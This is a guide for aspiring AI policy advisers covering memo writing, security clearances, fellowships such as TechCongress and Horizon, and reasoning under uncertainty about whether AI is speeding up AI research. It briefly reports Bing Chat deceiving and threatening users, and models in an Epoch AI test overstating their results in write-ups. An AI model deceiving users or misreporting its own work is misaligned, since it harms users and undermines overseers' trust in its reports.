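> You vote on the outside-testing amendment on Thursday at 10. I recommend voting yes if the sponsor will add money for CAISI to approve the testers. Developers of the largest models now choose whether to allow outside testing, and the amendment would require an outside test before release. Two companies in our state oppose it. They told us it would delay each release by three months but gave no evidence. The chair supports the amendment, and we think it will pass by one vote. We do not know whether there are enough qualified testers. If there are not, the requirement could stall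 releases for no benefit, so the sponsor should let CAISI postpone the start date. If you would rather vote no, you could offer a one-year pilot instead.

The memo begins with the decision and the deadline because the senator may stop reading after the first paragraph. It names the opponents, since the senator will hear from them, and it offers a way to vote no without dropping the subject. It doesn't explain how language models work because the vote doesn't depend on it, but the aide should have an explanation ready in case the senator asks.

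Employers test this skill early. TechCongress requires a technology policy memo with every application, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*.

### What security clearances open, and what they close

Some of the information an adviser needs is classified, such as intelligence about another country's AI programme. A security clearance is a decision that someone is eligible to see classified information. The United States has three levels of clearance, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*. The most sensitive intelligence has further restrictions, and access to it is called TS/SCI.

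To get a security clearance, a US citizen needs an agency to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information, according to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that RAND wrote for the US government. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check records and may interview people. An official then weighs the results against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, debts and drug use. An old or isolated problem may not matter much, but leaving it off the form is a serious breach of trust. People with a clearance can see only the material they need for their own work, so someone with a top secret clearance for a job on chip exports could not browse files on cyber operations.

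Getting a security clearance often takes months. ClearanceJobs reported that in 2026 defence contractors' staff waited an average of 243 days for a first top secret clearance and 197 days for a secret one. More than half of each wait fell before the investigation began or after it ended. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office estimates in its *Security Clearance Process* that clearance takes its own applicants three to four months on average and up to a year, all before a final job offer. Finances, relatives and foreign contacts can add time. AI researchers often work with people abroad, so they may have more to declare than most applicants.

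Older official figures on security clearance times are a poor basis for planning. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, and that much of the data the government published for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Many recruits can start work before their vetting is finished. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts the share at about 80%, but that figure covers everyone the government vets, including people who need no clearance, and only about half of agencies had supplied data.

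Members of Congress can see classified material because they hold elected office, but their aides need clearances, and each member's personal office can have at most two cleared aides. Committee staff hold most of the rest, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on congressional security clearances* (2023). Roll Call reported that only one aide in each Senate office, and only some staff in the House, were eligible for TS/SCI clearance. That Senate aide may well be a defence specialist, in which case the aide who knows most about AI cannot read the intelligence about it. Representative Sara Jacobs complained that such limits made it harder for members to legislate and oversee agencies.

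Secrecy also limits whom a cleared adviser can consult. Someone who reads a classified report of a foreign breakthrough can't show it to the university researcher who could best judge whether it is plausible. Even asking in general terms whether the technique might work may reveal what the government has learned. That leaves their cleared colleagues, who have mostly read the same reports and may share the same mistakes.

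### Ways in

A degree is the most conventional start. 80,000 Hours considers policy master's degrees, law degrees and relevant doctorates particularly useful in Washington, because senior posts often require one of these degrees and people who have one can enter the bureaucracy at a higher level. But a doctorate takes so long that it makes little sense for someone who wants it only as a way into policy work.

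Internships and junior research jobs take less time. A research assistant at a think tank can publish and meet officials, and 80,000 Hours rates such jobs as good preparation for Congress or the executive branch. It also says newcomers may need 20 or 30 informal conversations before they find a way into a new part of Washington.

Working on a campaign can lead straight to a job in Congress, because a winning candidate has an office to staff, but it also ties a person to one party. Almost all congressional jobs are partisan, and past work for one party, or even a donation, can rule someone out of jobs with the other. A campaign worker whose party loses the White House may have to wait four years or more for an appointed post. People who want to be able to work for either party usually avoid campaigns and donations and look for civil service jobs or nonpartisan fellowships.

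Other people do technical work first. 80,000 Hours thinks a technical background is often more valuable than a general policy one, but employers haven't always agreed. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot helped recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that technical applicants with no policy experience had seemed risky to hire, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which gives technical people enough policy training to make hiring them less risky.

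People can also apply directly to an agency. CAISI, for example, advertises for technical staff. 80,000 Hours advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to an influential post usually takes a long time, but it recommends the civil service to people who are already senior in another field.

Most federal jobs require US citizenship. Some congressional offices hire permanent residents, though it is harder for them to get in, and many think tanks are also open to non-citizens without permanent residency. State governments can be more flexible. In 2026 the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a year-long AI policy post at the California Department of Technology, paying $90,000 to $110,000, that was open to anyone with the right to work full-time in the United States.

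### Fellowships

A policy fellowship temporarily places an expert in a government office or think tank, often at an outside organisation's expense. The office can try out a technologist for little or nothing, and the technologist can find out whether they like the work.

TechCongress is the older of the two main programmes for AI. Travis Moore started it after six years on a House Democrat's staff, where he struggled to find anyone who could answer his technology questions. It has placed 140 technologists, and its 2026 class has 16 fellows, according to Roll Call. Selection takes eight to ten weeks. Applicants submit two essays, a policy memo, and a résumé without their name on it, so that the first round of review is blind. Those who advance have a 20-minute interview and a 45-minute interview, and the programme checks references before making any offer. New fellows spend three weeks learning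 about procedure, memo writing and oversight letters, then three weeks meeting offices to find one that will take them.

TechCongress says that every fellow so far has found a placement, and that a security clearance isn't necessary, though committees that handle secrets may be reluctant to take a fellow. It also says that fellows rarely get a law passed during their term. They read bills, meet interested groups and advise the permanent staff. In 2023 anyone with the right to work in the United States could apply, according to After School Africa's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. Applicants now have to be US citizens or qualify for DACA, a scheme that protects some people who came to the country illegally as children.

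The Horizon Fellowship places people in the executive branch and think tanks as well as Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs it, has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, and another 35 joined in 2026. The institute's first funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that some AI experts criticise for concentrating on long-term risks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the timetable for the next class. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, after which candidates had written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Part-time training runs from January to March 2027, fellows find their hosts in April and May, and most start work that summer, nearly a year after the application deadline.

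The Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond's think tank, runs a fellowship for conservatives. It had 20 fellows in summer 2026, when it was called the *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, and later became the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*. Unlike TechCongress, it teaches AI to people who mostly already have policy jobs, and they keep those jobs while studying for two or three hours a week. Fellows learn about chips, energy, jobs and children's safety, attend a weekend retreat, and complete a short memo or project with a mentor. They don't need a technical background.

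| Programme | Usual experience | Length | Pay | Where fellows work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TechCongress, senior fellow | 8 years or more | 12 to 13 months | $96,750 a year | Congress |
| Horizon, junior fellow | Under 3 years | 6 months | $78,000 a year | Think tanks |
| Horizon, fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months, renewable | $130,000 a year | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |
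| Horizon, senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months, renewable | $190,000 a year or more | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Varies | 8 weeks, part-time | Up to $1,500 in total | Their existing jobs |

Horizon paid its standard fellows $105,000 in 2023. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he didn't want the pay to be high enough to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Standard fellows now earn 24% more, so some may face a pay cut if they stay in government.

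Most fellows stay in policy. Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. About a third of TechCongress fellows remain in government, another third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and the rest return to industry, mostly in jobs that involve policy. Fewer stay in Congress itself, where 30 of the first 123 fellows became full-time staff, according to TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*.

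These figures don't show how many participants would have gone into policy anyway. Both programmes choose people who already want to work in policy, and neither reports what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected. Founders Pledge published *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows. Every fellow interviewed for it said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

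### The US Tech Force

The federal government has also tried to recruit technologists in large numbers. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), its human resources agency, launched the US Tech Force to hire early-career engineers and data specialists for two-year terms. The administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). OPM wanted a first group of 1,000, perhaps by the end of March 2026. Ten people had started as of May. The program had about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

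OPM had plenty of applicants. It tests and screens them centrally and sends agencies a shared list, so agencies don't each have to run their own competition. In a June memo, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) counted 1,829 qualified technology candidates across this and similar schemes. About 60 Tech Force recruits were at work that month. Agencies weren't used to hiring from a shared list, their personnel officers were unsure which rules applied, and onboarding was slow even after candidates accepted. Still, 500 is about twice the number the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

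Tech Force recruits earn between $150,000 and $200,000, far more than early-career federal staff normally do. But few of them will advise on AI policy. Many work in self-contained engineering teams, and OPM planned to put some on detecting fraud in federal employees' health insurance. For a would-be adviser, the Tech Force is mainly a well-paid way to learn how an agency works. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, an older program for experienced technologists, is much smaller. Its 2026 class has 17 people, according to GSA, which runs it.

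### Britain and the European Union

Britain fills most civil service posts by open competition, and graduates can also enter through the Fast Stream, which moves them between departments. Citizens of the UK, Ireland and Commonwealth countries can apply if they have the right to work, as can many EU citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit. Some security and diplomatic posts are open only to British citizens. Higher levels of security clearance normally require several years' residence in the country, which can be a bigger obstacle than nationality for a researcher who has just arrived. Ministers choose their own special advisers, who are political appointees and leave when the minister does. Doctoral students can try policy work through short placements at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs MPs and peers.

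British officials tend to move between subjects more than American ones do. Ben Carroll, who leads UK AISI's work with national security bodies, previously worked on military capability and regional security at the Ministry of Defence and led AI regulation work at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

Permanent EU officials normally have to be citizens of a member state, pass a competition and work in at least two EU languages. The competitions are slow, so the European Commission also hires specialists on fixed-term contracts, including technical staff for its AI Office. National governments also lend experts to the Commission. Graduates can apply for the Commission's five-month paid traineeships, a few of which are reserved for people from outside the EU. Members of the European Parliament choose their own assistants, much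 as members of Congress do.

### Whether to get general experience first

Newcomers often hear that they should take whatever policy job they can get, learn how government works, perhaps earn a master's degree, and specialise in AI later. There are good reasons for this advice. The first job is the hardest to get, and the contacts made there lead to the second. Knowledge of budgets and committees also stays useful when the technology or the party in power changes.

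One objection to this route is that it takes too long. A graduate who starts in early 2027, spends two years in a junior post and two more on a master's degree would begin a fellowship in 2031. Congress, the states and the White House are all writing AI rules now, and rules are hard to reverse once officials and companies have adapted to them. Horizon has added a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, because it says a shortage of expert staff is delaying the federal response to AI's security risks. According to the notice that Opportunity Desk republished in 2026, fellows will be placed full-time in the executive branch "as soon as possible". Horizon recruits fellows, so it has reason to stress the shortage, but the slow start of the Tech Force suggests that agencies do struggle to bring in experts quickly.

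The urgent programme is not much help to beginners. Binghamton University describes it as a route for people who already have government or policy experience. If important decisions come within a few years, the people able to advise on them will mostly be those who already know the procedures and can learn enough about AI, along with a few technical experts who can learn the procedures quickly.

The advice to start with general experience doesn't suit everyone. An engineer with ten years' experience would waste time starting again in an unrelated junior post, and should probably apply for a fellowship now. An official who already knows how to get a rule through clearance could move to AI straight away. A new graduate is unlikely to reach a senior post by 2029 whatever they do, but can choose where to start. An assistant on the House Science Committee or in the Bureau of Industry and Security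 learns the same procedures as an assistant anywhere else, and will already be there if a decision on AI comes early.

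## Giving cautious advice when the evidence is incomplete

Advisers on AI will rarely have enough evidence to be sure what to recommend. A cautious adviser states this uncertainty, gives weight to severe outcomes, and prefers steps that leave room to correct a mistake. This can mean recommending fast action or opposing a regulation, although people easily confuse caution with delay or regulation. For example, a cautious adviser might urge a minister to act this week, before a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. They might also oppose a licensing bill that would write this year's safety tests into a law Congress would struggle to amend.

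### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

If a law passed in 2025 had made SWE-bench Verified the official test of coding ability, developers would still have to run it, even though OpenAI has since abandoned it as unreliable. But a government that waited for proof that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might not get that proof until there was an attack.

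An adviser will usually hear more about unnecessary rules than about missing ones. Companies complain at once about a useless rule, but the people a missing rule would have protected don't know they needed it until something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so their readers have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### How much proof to ask for

AI researchers disagree about how to advise governments when the evidence is incomplete. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* article with 20 authors, argues that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. A 2024 forerunner by 17 of them argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence.

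There is a good case for that standard. A ban or a licensing scheme costs a lot and is hard to undo, and almost anyone can describe a frightening future harm. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, saying that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to first establish AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Restricting a model won't achieve much if it only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine.

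Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding proof before acting can prevent the proof from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes deceived and threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could help an opponent in court. Without a duty to keep records, some of the evidence officials say they are waiting for will never exist.

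Casper and colleagues deal with incomplete evidence by separating two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do with an AI system, and a process rule governs how the developer goes about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals that would produce evidence, such as registering frontier models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of these in February 2025, while the United States and Britain had each met one, by setting up a government institute.

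They also point out that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and the article did not list those ties. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, though it doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

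The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 article itself called for a registry and incident reporting, without saying what regulators should do about either. After his veto, Newsom commissioned a group that included several of the same people. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) counted predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, alongside harms already observed. The camps still disagree mostly about whether governments should compel companies to produce information, and how much that would cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a mistaken registration duty "practically negligible". That seems to understate it, because somebody in a small agency has to read the filings, and a long, vague filing can reassure officials who should be worried. Still, an adviser can reasonably ask for much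 stronger evidence before backing a ban than before backing a duty to report.

### Numbers in place of vague words

In March 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent what the phrase meant. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

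Kent proposed tying such words to numbers. American intelligence agencies now do so under *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015):

| Words | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The words still need the numbers beside them, because a minister who reads "unlikely" may think of one chance in ten, when on this scale it can mean more than two in five. The scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%, which is where many people would put the chance of the worst outcomes from a single AI release. Under the directive, analysts are to keep their confidence separate from the probability. "70%, with low confidence" means that the adviser's best estimate is 70%, but the evidence is thin and one new fact could change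 that estimate a lot.

Exact probabilities can contain real information even when they look falsely precise. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examined 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to match the intelligence agencies' categories made them less accurate. Those questions resolved fairly soon, however, and the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, object that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. An adviser can concede most of this and still give a number, provided the adviser explains the reasons for it and nobody presents it as a measurement. Using numbers at least lets two officials see when one means 2% by "serious risk" and the other means 40%.

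### Findings and recommendations

A minister cannot decide what to do from numbers alone. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr distinguished several roles for experts. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to one preferred option, while an honest broker sets out the range of options and what each would involve. Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to experts who present a political preference as though it followed from the science.

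Policy advisers can't always lay out the options without choosing one, because their bosses want a recommendation. But they can separate the findings from the recommendation in a memo, and ask a colleague who opposes the recommendation whether the findings are fair. A sentence such as "the evidence demands a pause" fails that test because evidence about what a model can do does not determine how much delay is worth accepting.

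Readers should also separate evidence from recommendations when they use other people's work. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how AI had changed its own research, and in the same document argued that governments should require every AI lab to publish such figures. An official could accept either the figures or the proposal and reject the other.

### Deciding in advance what to do

An if-then commitment is a promise by a developer or government to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain capability. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. The commitment also gives officials time to prepare, which matters if drafting the response would take longer than the warning allows. A usable commitment needs a measurable trigger, a person who decides whether the model has met it, and a response prepared in advance.

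Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has been met. The company publishes risk reports that cover, among other things, the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the February 2026 report and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not, it believed, twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning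 threshold.

If nobody can measure a quantity to within a factor of two, whoever measures it has a lot of say over when a trigger based on it takes effect. One remedy is to require precautions unless a developer shows that it is below the threshold. Officials could also use several cruder triggers that outsiders can check.

Reversible steps are easier to recommend when evidence is limited. A government might recruit and vet model testers now, and decide in a year whether to make the tests compulsory. Congress can add a sunset clause, which ends a legal requirement on a fixed date unless members vote to renew it. Such steps aren't always easy to reverse in practice, because companies build products around a rule and agencies hire staff to enforce it. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since a developer may publish a model's weights in the meantime and copies can't be reliably recalled.

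Finally, an adviser should say what would change their mind, ideally with a date. For example, they could write, "We will withdraw this recommendation if the next two models show no faster improvement." The minister then knows what to watch, and the adviser will find it harder to explain away an awkward result. A promise to reconsider "if new evidence emerges" is too vague to commit anyone to anything.

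### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

These techniques are easiest to judge on a real question, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research. The answer matters for nearly every other decision on AI. In recursive self-improvement, models help build better models, which then help even more. If this happens, every timetable for preparing would be too slow.

#### Time horizons

METR produces the best-known measure of the trend. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has models try the same tasks. It fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to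 27 hours for public models in November 2025, doubling about every 3.6 months.

The measure has well-known weaknesses. A model that succeeds on half of the 27-hour tasks is far from reliable. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, January 2026) objects that every task had to be one a computer could score, that few tasks penalized mistakes, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Estimates are also imprecise at the top of the range, where models fail few of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for one model.

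METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on those where success depends on judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when software can check the answer. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a good research question when nobody will know for a year whether it was good.

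Evidence from real work gives a much shorter length for the tasks that agents complete half the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November document that called for compulsory reporting, estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents did 79% of the work of monitoring training runs without help, but only 35% of the work of launching them. These figures put the length at two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

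Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this sort of gap as proof that the famous trend lines mislead people. After adjusting for faulty tasks, he finds that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time last about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Some gap is normal, he explains, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist working on familiar code may be up to ten times as fast. That could account for the whole gap at 50% success but not at the stricter 80% standard, where he finds 33-fold and 41-fold gaps. A cautious adviser would therefore use METR's figures for the direction and rough speed of the trend, and company data for what AI can do in an office today.

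#### What the companies' own records show

AI's ability to complete long tasks is only indirect evidence of faster research. For more direct evidence, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty.

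That estimate depends partly on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's measure of the speed-up on benchmarks ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain much of it.

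Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to share its overall conclusions and took no payment, so there is little reason to suspect it softened them, but an adviser who relies on the assessment is relying mostly on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

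Google DeepMind gave a different answer in October. It had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

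At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the October figures. Perhaps things changed in those weeks, or perhaps AI helped Google release models more often without making each one improve faster. People also speak more loosely in interviews than in technical reports, and an AI company's executives have reasons to make its progress sound impressive. The October figures deserve more weight until Google publishes newer ones.

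#### Tests of independent research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can do research alone. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave each a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

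In November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research questions, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies.

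Epoch AI's results need not contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, because the studies measured different things. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them. A researcher who can run five experiments in the time one used to take may make faster progress even if the AI produces no good ideas. Epoch AI's results are therefore strong evidence against full automation in late 2026 but weak evidence about speed-up. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that rising activity does not by itself establish faster science.

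### What an 18-month delay could mean

Some proposed AI laws would not take effect for 18 months. If AI models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete half the time) kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. A time horizon of 27 hours today would grow to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The answer is sensitive to the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 and about 196 days for the whole period it had measured.

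| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | 27 hours becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 5 | 32 times | 864 hours |
| 131 days | 4.2 | 18 times | About 490 hours |
| 196 days | 2.8 | 7 times | About 190 hours |

Even the slowest of these would leave officials regulating models very different from the ones they had in mind. But the trend may not hold, because reinforcement learning may stop producing such large gains, or developers may run short of money, chips or good training tasks. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times as it received more data. The trend could also steepen if AI takes over more of the research. Danger also depends on who can use a model and what safeguards it has, so it does not grow 32-fold when a model can work on tasks 32 times as long.

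### A worked memo

Suppose a senator asks for advice on this evidence. The request, proposal and probabilities below are invented, but the studies are real.

> You asked whether AI is speeding up AI research. On Tuesday you decide whether to co-sponsor a bill that would make the largest AI developers report on it every quarter. It is very likely (about 90%) that AI is speeding up research at one or more leading companies. There is a roughly even chance (50%) that Anthropic's models are improving at least twice as fast as they did before October 2025. We have low confidence in that second figure because Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence from publication and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October. There is almost no chance (under 5%) that AI can already run a leading company's research without people. We recommend that you co-sponsor the bill if it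 starts within six months and expires after three years unless Congress renews it. The start date matters because models may be able to do tasks three times as long after six months, but 32 times as long after 18. Companies will say that reporting takes up researchers' time and could reveal secrets. The second point is fair, so the detailed figures should go to CAISI in confidence. We do not recommend limits on research now, but we will start drafting options so that we can bring them to you within two weeks if two companies report that their rate of progress has doubled. We would cut our 90% estimate to about 50% if Anthropic's next two models fell back to the old trend. We would raise our 5% estimate if a model invented a training method as good as the best new human one in a test like Epoch AI's.

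The recommendation makes sense under most of the estimates, because the bill would help the senator find out which one is right. The adviser doesn't have to settle before Tuesday whether the speed-up is 1.3 times or 3 times. A proposal to limit research, by contrast, could do a lot of damage if the speed-up turned out to be small.

Other readers of the same findings would write a different memo. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi expects full recursive self-improvement to go badly and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report. An adviser could think him too pessimistic and still mention the subpoena option to the senator, because it would get the evidence faster than a new law.

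### A break-even calculation

For a costly measure, it can help to work out how likely the harm would have to be to justify it. Take a compulsory safety review before each release of a frontier model. All the numbers here are invented. A review costs $50m, including the value lost while customers wait. A severe accident would cost $100bn, and the review would prevent one in five such accidents. The review pays for itself if the chance of an accident per release is above

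cost of review ÷ (cost of harm × share prevented) = $50m ÷ ($100bn × 0.2) = 0.25%,

or 1 in 400.

| Assumption changed | Break-even chance per release |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 400 |
| The review costs $500m | 1 in 40 |
| The review prevents one accident in 50 | 1 in 40 |
| The accident costs $1 trillion | 1 in 4,000 |

This partly answers the objection that nobody can estimate such risks, because the adviser only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 20, both should favour the review on these assumptions, so the adviser doesn't need to resolve their disagreement. If the second expert instead says 1 in 10,000, the advice depends on which expert is right.

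The table also shows that the quality of the review matters, though people argue about it less than about the size of the danger. A review that catches almost nothing isn't worth having even if the danger is large. The method works badly for harms a society could not recover from, because any value assigned to them is arbitrary and the answer then depends on who chose it.

### False alarms and false reassurance

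A review will sometimes hold back a safe model, and the calculation leaves out that cost too. If the review wrongly blocks one release in 20, at $400m each time, it adds an average of $20m per release and moves the break-even point from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 290.

False alarms also damage advisers' credibility. In early 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu and one of them died. Advisers feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme that December after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job soon afterwards.

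The fear was reasonable, but *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) criticised how officials responded. The officials treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision, when they could have stockpiled it and watched for more cases. Russell Alexander, a medical adviser, asked what evidence would justify moving from a stockpile to mass vaccination, but never got a proper answer.

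Even a reversible precaution can look like a false alarm afterwards. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have cited the episode ever since as an example of exaggerated fear. An adviser who recommends such a step should say beforehand that it will probably prove unnecessary, because it is hard to convince people later that the adviser expected this.

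False reassurance is harder to notice because it has no visible effect until harm occurs. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. Those successes were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because even if every launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still be a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. Years of AI releases without a catastrophe justify some confidence about similar models, but much less about models that can do things their predecessors couldn't.

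False reassurance can damage an adviser more than a false alarm. After a false alarm, the decision-maker discounts the next warning. An adviser who reassured a minister just before a disaster may not get another chance, and the minister may stop trusting the whole office. Advisers therefore have a selfish reason to warn about everything, but doing so soon makes their warnings useless.

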